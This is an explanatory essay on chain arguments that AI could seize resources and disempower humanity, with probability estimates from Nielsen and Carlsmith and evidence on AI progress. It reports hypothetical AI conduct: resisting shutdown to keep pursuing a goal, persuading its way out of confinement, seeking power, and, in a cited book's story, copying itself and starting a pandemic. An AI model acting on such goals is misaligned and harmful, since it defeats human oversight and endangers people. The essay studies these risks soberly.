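# Multi-Step Arguments for an AI Resource Catastrophe, and What Small Probabilities of Large Harms Justify Spending

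## The argument and the ideas needed to assess it

Some of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe describe a chain of events, each of which makes the next possible. In the version about resources, people first build a machine with roughly human intellectual ability. That machine helps to produce others far more capable than any person. At least one of these pursues a goal, in the sense that a chess program pursues checkmate, and more energy, matter, land or computing power would always help it achieve that goal a little better. People fail to stop it from taking these resources, and it takes so much that people die or permanently lose control of their future.

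The chain serves as an argument for AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to keep them under control. To assess the argument, we need to ask how probable it is that every event in the chain happens, and how much spending is justified if that probability is small but the loss would be enormous. The probability alone doesn't determine the budget, since a person may think the catastrophe unlikely and still favor a large budget, or think it likely and doubt that research would change anything.

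### Where the argument came from

Fear of machines taking over is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage.

The idea that AI could improve rapidly by designing its own successors came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine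 would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry about AI grew out of that condition.

Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since doubted it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, sorted the positions by analogy with a nuclear pile. Let *k* be the further improvement that each unit of improvement in intelligence makes possible. If *k* is below one, the gains shrink each round and the process dies out. If *k* is slightly above one, growth is steady, spread across the world economy, and slow enough that people have some chance to react. A single system races ahead of everyone else only if *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly.

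*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result. He also gave an early argument for the step in which people fail to stop the machine. He argued that competition between countries and companies is so strong that a ban would only ensure that someone else built the machine first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually persuade them to do something that let it out.

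The argument also needs a reason why an AI system would seek people's resources. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an example that people still use. He imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This could happen without malice if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized the point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. A talk on that paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once someone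 switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. Space, time, energy and matter also help with almost any goal. In *The superintelligent will* (2012), Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. Whether AI systems would in fact behave this way is an empirical question that the thesis alone does not settle.

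The most confident version of the argument is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every person on Earth will die. In the book's illustrative story, an AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, and eventually covers the planet with power plants and solar panels. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the argument, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that the book leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what people will do before the first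 superhuman system exists.

Good, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree on much of the argument but disagree sharply about what to do. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could then protect them from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

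### What counts as a resource catastrophe

A resource catastrophe is an outcome in which AI systems take so much energy, matter, land or computing power for their own ends that people die or permanently lose control of their future. This definition excludes harms from people using AI for their own ends, such as a company whose data centers drive up the price of electricity or a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count human misuse, organizational failure, competitive pressure and AI systems that act on the wrong objectives among the routes to disaster. The resource argument concerns only the last of these, so the probability of a resource catastrophe is at most part of the total risk from AI.

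"People die or permanently lose control" covers several quite different endings. Sienicki and Sienicki, who build on earlier work by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, separate three:

- *Extinction*: no living member of the human species remains.
- *Irreversible collapse*: people may survive, but they have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- *Permanent disempowerment*: people have lost for good any meaningful influence over where civilization is going, and any realistic way to regain it. They might still be numerous, healthy and rich.

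The three outcomes can overlap, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, and a collapse could last for centuries and still be reversible if the survivors' descendants can rebuild. Permanence needs a separate argument, since a failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. An AI that intercepted all the sunlight headed for Earth would presumably cause extinction, while one that controlled the world's power stations and factories but kept everybody fed might cause only disempowerment.

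The definition also covers much smaller events than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If an AI system diverted a region's electricity to its own computers and a thousand people died, that would be a resource catastrophe. A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little without a specific outcome and a date by which it would happen, because two people who give 10% and 1% may be estimating different outcomes or using different dates.

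### The probability of a chain

A multi-step argument can be improbable even when each of its steps is probable. Five steps with a probability of 80% each have a combined probability of about 33%, and ten such steps about 11%. People who accept each step in turn may therefore believe the whole argument far more firmly than they should. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised this objection in 2007 against speculation about future technologies, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed it in 2012 in a survey of the case for an intelligence explosion.

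The complaint's arithmetic is correct, but its implications for AI depend on the numbers being multiplied.

Suppose a commuter keeps a record for 100 working days. It rains on 30 of them. On 18 of the rainy days the bus runs late, and on 9 of those 18 days the commuter misses a train. Going by this record, the probability of rain is 30/100, or 0.3. The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that another event has happened. The probability of a late bus given rain, written P(late | rain), is 18/30, or 0.6. The probability of a missed train given both rain and a late bus is 9/18, or 0.5. The *joint probability* is the probability that all three happen on the same day, which is 9/100, or 0.09.

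The *chain rule* connects these numbers. It gives a joint probability as the product of each step's probability, conditional on all the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

For the commuter this is 30/100 × 18/30 × 9/18. The 30s and 18s cancel, leaving 9/100. The same cancellation happens with any numbers, as long as none of the conditions has a probability of zero. The chain rule is therefore an identity, and using it requires no assumption about how the weather affects the buses.

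*Independence* is a much stronger condition. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Rain and late buses are far from independent. The bus was also late on 7 of the 70 dry days, so it was late on 25 days in all, and the overall probability of a late bus is 0.25, compared with 0.6 in the rain. The commuter also missed the train on 3 days that did not have both rain and a late bus, which makes 12 days in all and an overall probability of 0.12. Multiplying the three overall probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.12, or 0.009, which is a tenth of the right answer. The same mistake can also make the result too high. For a dry day with a late bus, the overall probabilities give 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175, but the record shows 0.07.

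So the probability for each link in the AI chain must assume that all the earlier links have already come true. For "people fail to stop it", this means estimating the probability in a world that contains a vastly capable machine with a resource-hungry goal. That world may differ a great deal from today's, both in its dangers and in how frightened and well prepared people are. A gut feeling about today's world corresponds to the commuter's 0.25. Yudkowsky calls one way of getting a falsely low total from multiplying probabilities along a chain the "multiple-stage fallacy".

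Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same rule to AI. They write the probability of a permanent catastrophe through a civilization-wide disaster as the probability of the disaster times the probability of a permanent outcome given the disaster, and they note that this doesn't assume independence. They then add a second term for permanent outcomes that arrive without such a disaster, for instance through a slow handover of decisions to machines. The second term is needed because a chain gives the probability of only one route to an outcome, and there may be others. In the commuter's record, this term corresponds to the 3 missed trains that didn't involve rain followed by a late bus.

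These terms also help clarify the most confident claims in the debate. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a claim about the conditional probability that everyone dies given that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. A reader could accept it in full and still think the joint probability is low because nobody will build superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky goes further in conversation. Kraus reports that he told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if the chain were the only route to that death, every link would need a conditional probability of at least 99.5%, including the link in which people fail to prevent it.

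There are no past cases of people building superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability here expresses how confident a person is, given the evidence. The chain rule can still be used to check whether someone's probabilities are consistent. Someone who gives 0.5 to the first link, and 0.2 to the rest of the chain given the first, is committed to 0.1 for the whole chain. The rule doesn't establish whether 0.5 was a reasonable estimate.

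### From a probability to a decision

To answer the second question, about spending, we need the idea of *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bicycle is worth $1,000 and there is a 4% chance that someone steals it this year. The expected loss is 0.04 × $1,000, or $40. A better lock that halves the chance of theft to 2% reduces the expected loss by $20, so it is worth buying at $15. A $15 lock that lowered the chance only to 3% would not be worth buying, because it would reduce the expected loss by only $10.

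The risk is 4% in both cases. Whether the lock is worth buying depends on how far it lowers that risk, which is called the *absolute risk reduction* and is two percentage points or one here. Similarly, a high probability of AI catastrophe does not justify a research program that would not change it, but a program that reliably reduced a low probability by a small amount might be well worth its cost.

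Reasoning of this kind is almost as old as the argument itself. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and used that sum as a unit, the "keynes". He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million keynes, but doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it. On these figures the machine's value is a billion times its cost, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost. But Good added that the value could be positive or negative, since the machine might save the human race or make it redundant. If a bad machine would destroy as much value as a good one would create, whether building one has positive expected value depends on which outcome is likelier, not on the billion-to-one ratio.

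Good returned to the theme in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. Bostrom wrote much the same in 2003. Both asked only for serious attention, which requires little spending. The case for larger requests depends more on multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. For any probability above zero and any budget, some loss is large enough to make the product exceed the budget. Philosophers discuss the resulting problem under the name of Pascal's mugging.

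## Writing the argument as a list of steps

To put a probability on the resource argument, we first need to write it as a list of events. The wording and number of the steps can change the answer severalfold, so we need to choose them as carefully as we estimate the probabilities.

### How to write the list

The easiest way to write the list is to start with the final outcome. The outcome needs a date and a description clear enough that people looking back from that date could agree on whether it had happened. The choice of outcome also affects which steps the list needs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself imply human extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt. A list that ends in extinction, rather than in a large number of deaths, therefore needs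 a step in which the survivors die too.

The earlier steps should be just as definite. A step such as "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague to check. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks instead whether AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion.

Next, we put the steps in order, so that each assumes the earlier ones have happened. For each step, we then check whether the outcome could happen without it. For example, a list that requires an AI system to escape from its developers' computers would leave out a system that its developers had already put in charge of a power grid. If the outcome doesn't need a step, we can broaden the step, or keep it and accept that the product of the steps' probabilities is the probability of only one route to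 the outcome.

Finally, look between the steps for claims that the argument needs but nobody has stated.

### Premises that nobody states

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how common such gaps are in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many leading figures in AI. Two large language models separately broke the guests' opinions down into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared and merged their results. A premise counted as unstated if the speaker never voiced it but needed it to get from the stated premises to the conclusion. About 96% of the chains of reasoning behind 1,130 conclusions on the risks and effects of AI had at least one unstated premise.

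That figure depends on the models' judgment of what an argument needs and on the assumption that the speakers were trying to be coherent. It also includes gaps that hardly matter. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, including the premise that the destruction of humanity would be bad, which few listeners would dispute.

Missing claims about what causes what are more worth looking for, and speakers left about half of their causal claims unstated. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who finds the extinction scenarios implausible, told Fridman that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. According to the models' analysis, his conclusion depends on the unstated premise that AI safety will develop in a similar way. Someone could accept everything LeCun said about jet engines and still reject that premise.

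The resource argument has a gap of this kind too. People often support it by saying that resources are useful for almost any goal, which is the core of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
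- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI system would not necessarily take resources just because they are useful to it. One step in a written list should therefore include the claim that the system would take resources from people who need them, so that anyone estimating the total probability has to give that claim a probability.

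### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen worked through a short chain in a blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which he wrote shortly before his 2011 book on open science. He took three events from Vinge's essay on superhuman intelligence:

- *A*: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- *B*: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
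- *C*: this transforms the world enormously and begins what Vinge called the "post-human era".

Nielsen assumed that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. "C happens" then means the same as "all three happen", and anyone who supposes B has already supposed A. The chain rule therefore shortens to

P(C) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) × P(A)

Nielsen asked what range of values for P(C) a reasonable person could hold. He thought nobody understood brains or machine intelligence well enough to justify a very high or very low probability. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He therefore kept every probability away from the extremes, using a wide range for people with strong opinions and a narrower one for moderates.

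| Event | Outer range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

The outer range is therefore 0.2% to just over 70%, and the moderate range is about 1% to 50%. Nielsen concluded that even the extreme skeptic's 0.2% is close to a serious possibility, and that anyone who calls the whole idea nonsense should give a carefully argued reason.

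One weakness was the wording of C. Nielsen wrote that the world would become "utterly unrecognizable", and a reader replied that the continents would still be there. Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague, and later explained that C was about people losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth. But if B is true, computers far more intelligent than people already exist, so C follows almost automatically on this reading. If we replace his range for C with a probability of one, the outer range becomes 1% to 81%, and the skeptic's figure is five times as high as before.

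His readers' main objection was about the number of steps. The first comment complained that if every reasonable probability lies between 1/5 and 4/5, the range for three steps is settled before anyone has thought about AI. An anonymous reader developed the point by adding a step between B and C, in which the new intelligences care about humanity and the physical world instead of withdrawing into virtual worlds of their own. If we call this step B′, Nielsen's reply was that

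P(C|B) = P(C|B′) × P(B′|B)

provided that C requires B′. This is an identity, so adding the step changes nothing.

The reader accepted the identity but said it missed the point. By Nielsen's reasoning, each half of the divided step would get its own range of 0.2 to 0.9. Together they would give 0.04 to 0.81, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 for the undivided step. The outer range for the whole chain would then run from 0.04% to 66%, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. The reader also listed nine events. If each had a range of 0.1 to 0.9, their combined probability would run from one in a billion to 39%.

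Nielsen was right about the identity. If someone's probabilities are consistent, splitting a step cannot change the total, because the probabilities of the parts must multiply to the probability of the whole step. Each part must therefore be more probable than the whole. As the reader also calculated, if we divide a step with a probability of at least 0.1 into three equally likely parts, each part must have a probability of at least 0.46.

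The reader was right about the ranges. A rule that gives every uncertain step a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 cannot be correct both for a step and for the pieces of that step, so Nielsen's 0.2% depends partly on the fact that he wrote three steps. He denied using such a rule and said he had tried splitting A in several ways without getting much below 0.1 unless he stretched a number somewhere. That is a better defense than the identity, though he admitted he hadn't spent much time trying.

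Nielsen also gave a way to check such estimates. Suppose someone thinks that, once people build human-level computers, four further conditions must hold before the machines operate freely, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The product is 1/16, so there would be a more than 93% chance that the machines stay locked away. Nielsen found this absurd, since almost no significant technology has stayed locked away for long, and concluded that the four numbers must be too low. Any argument split into steps can be checked the same way, by multiplying the probabilities and asking whether the product would have been believable as a direct estimate.

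Another reader doubted that people can pass this check, and bet that if you ask somebody for the probability of an event, and then separately for the conditional probabilities leading up to it, the answers won't match. If people's errors also lean in one direction, every extra step adds to the error, so it would be better to ask for the overall probability directly. But this assumes that direct answers are less biased, and the reader gave no evidence for that. It seems safer to ask both ways and reconsider the numbers if the results differ.

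### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report is about the risk that AI systems seeking power nobody intended them to have will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The systems he has in mind, which he calls APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"), have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do by gaining power over people.

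He gave each premise a credence, or degree of confidence, assuming that all the earlier premises are true. The last column below shows the running product of these credences.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
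| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% credences reduce the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he was much less sure about a system that only had to behave well in the conditions it would actually meet. He also thought testing would reveal many problems, and the threat of regulation and liability would make developers reluctant to deploy doubtful systems. As for whether the damage would grow into disempowerment, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The world might well respond in time, although he thought things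 would look dire by then.

The product is about 5%, but Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The table therefore records one person's opinion about the period up to 2070, as it stood in 2021, when GPT-3 was his example of a large language model. Other people have since given very different numbers for the same premises.

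Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if deploying it didn't look attractive. A system that didn't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The bound holds only if the six credences are right, so it does not show that the true risk is at least 5%.

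He also worried about the effect that Nielsen's readers had noticed. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case a longer list will produce a lower total. To test his own numbers, he wrote a version with three premises:

- It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
- It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
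- The unsafe ones disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

These probabilities multiply to 4.55%, which he rounds to 5%. He gives the difficulty premise 35% here instead of 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems.

He then reworded the three premises as ways for things to go well. There is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If they are much harder, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophe follows. Each of these is enough to avoid the outcome, so we add up the separate ways of escaping it:

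0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

In this form, reluctance to give high probabilities would make the risk look larger instead of smaller. Restating all six premises positively, with chances of escape of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, also gives about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agreement between these versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with one another. He also doubted that the exercise removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The numbers are still slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises are true, so are the three in the shorter list, so the shorter list should be at least as probable. Before rounding, however, the shorter list has a probability of 4.55% and the six premises have 5.14%. Carlsmith regarded differences of this size as noise, but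 the same comparison would reveal a larger error in someone else's numbers.

### The chain for a resource catastrophe

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of a different outcome from a resource catastrophe. A resource catastrophe can be a regional disaster that leaves humanity in control, and AI systems might disempower people through political manipulation or control of weapons without taking much energy, matter, land or computing power. His last premise is also unnecessary for a resource catastrophe, because a permanent loss of control counts as one whether or not it ruins humanity's long-term potential.

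The two arguments also require different AI capabilities. Carlsmith deliberately set a lower bar than human-level AI or superintelligence, because a system exceptionally good at hacking or persuasion might be dangerous without being good at everything. The resource argument usually includes both human-level AI and something far more capable as steps.

The largest gap is that Carlsmith's premises refer to seeking power but don't specify what goals the power would serve or how much would be enough. In his discussion, he contrasts ordinary human ambitions with "resource-hungry" goals, such as maximizing something across all of space and time. He also notes that a system with only short-term objectives has less reason to gather resources for later use.

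One of his examples is an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to town A but not town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain power. If its only goal is to keep town A supplied, a hundred more power stations may add nothing, though a system with the goal of making the supply ever more certain might keep acquiring them. A resource catastrophe of the kind Bostrom described requires a goal with no such stopping point. It also requires Thorstad's further claim to be true, namely that the system's other goals, if it has any, don't restrain it.

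With these premises written in, the argument has five steps. Each has to happen by the end of 2070, the date that Carlsmith used:

1. *Human-level AI.* People build an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person.
2. *Far greater capability.* Such systems help to produce others that far outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
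3. *Goals that call for unlimited resources.* At least one of these far more capable systems, once in use, pursues a goal that more resources would always help it achieve, and tries to take resources that people depend on.
4. *Failure to stop it.* People, with whatever AI systems they still control, fail to prevent it from taking those resources.
5. *Catastrophic loss.* As a result, people die or permanently lose control of their future.

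The wording makes each step depend on the one before, as in Nielsen's chain. If E1 to E5 stand for the five events, the probability of reaching the end by this route is

P(E5) = P(E1) × P(E2|E1) × P(E3|E2) × P(E4|E3) × P(E5|E4)

The step about goals combines three claims: somebody puts the system to use, its goal has no stopping point, and it tries to take what people need instead of finding resources elsewhere. A reader who finds that too much for a single estimate can split the step, as long as the probabilities of the parts multiply to a number the reader would also accept for the whole.

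A catastrophe could also happen without all five steps. An AI system well below human level in most respects could divert enough electricity to kill people, but the product covers only catastrophes that involve every step.

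## Checking the evidence for each step

Researchers can measure how close today's AI models are to human-level ability, but for the later steps of the argument they rely more on theory, analogy and experiments on much weaker systems.

### Human-level AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through many steps on their own. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

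A model's time horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long the AI works on it. The model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

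The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working year of about 2,000 hours in less than two years.

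The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

A bigger doubt is whether these tasks represent intellectual work in general. A computer can check most of the answers, which makes such tasks easy to use in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. METR's newer tests include some of this harder-to-check work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows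 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI found its agents similarly uneven in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the well-known trend lines mislead. He estimated the length of task that agents can do with 80% reliability inside those companies. An extrapolation from METR's results gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI was 133 times shorter, or about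 12 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from the comparison. The best models may belong to Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, and some of the tasks employees give agents may be impossible. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. But a gap that large is still a reason to be cautious about treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary professional work.

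The most aggressive published forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They mean the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a higher bar than human-level AI.

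Forecasters have recently erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported the opposite error. In January she had guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March one model was already estimated at 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though it was based on different tasks.

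These disputes are mostly about whether human-level AI will arrive in two years or twenty, but the step allows until the end of 2070. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. They answered before most of the progress described here. The step would fail only if progress on open-ended work stalled for decades, or if people stopped development and kept it stopped. A widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks over several more generations of models would be evidence of a stall. If experts began to prefer the research directions that models propose to their own, that would be strong evidence against a stall.

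### Far greater capability

The usual argument for the second step is a modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that the world's research effort grows less than 5% a year. They estimate that each year the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold, and improvements after the main training add roughly another factor of three. The total thinking AI systems can do is therefore growing hundreds of times faster than the human total. AI adds little to research while its total is still small, but once that total rivals the human one, overall research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

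Some of that effort would go into AI itself, which creates a feedback loop. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure these returns by *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort to date doubles. This number plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*.

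Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but the work goes four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as good, and the next doubling of effort takes 1.4 times as long. Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than one. Based on the existing estimates, Eth and Davidson thought a value above one was plausible, though very uncertain.

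The calculation assumes that better software speeds up research in proportion. But researchers also need computers for experiments, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. If software that is four times as good makes research only twice as fast, an *r* of 2 produces no acceleration. Any part of the work that can't speed up also limits the whole. If experiments take half of a project's time, making everything else a hundred times faster only about doubles the project's speed.

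Thorstad raised several objections of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He also pointed to bottlenecks, physical limits, and fields in which exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvements in performance. He concluded that a prediction of decades of accelerating growth needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given.

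In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided relevant evidence, using internal data to which Anthropic gave it unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mainly because of this result. Its model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that date.

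Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed is also compatible with *r* below one, since a single jump doesn't show whether the next will be larger or smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days. But people there still choose the priorities and judge the results, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a study of programmers outside the laboratories, who wrote more code with AI agents without finishing more software, because people still had to review all the code.

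Most of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, but the step only requires that AI systems far outperform the best people at research, engineering, strategy and persuasion by 2070. Thorstad's objections are much stronger against reaching that level in months than against reaching it over forty years of ordinary progress. They matter more for the fourth step, because slower progress gives people time to react. The best way to learn whether there is a fast feedback loop is to watch whether the speedup keeps growing at companies whose computing power grows no faster than before. Persuasion and strategy need separate tests, because success in programming may not carry over to them.

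### Goals that call for unlimited resources

The third step is the hardest to assess, because it requires predicting what systems that don't exist yet will try to do. The main argument for the step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources. Two groups of researchers have stated versions of this thesis mathematically and proved results about them.

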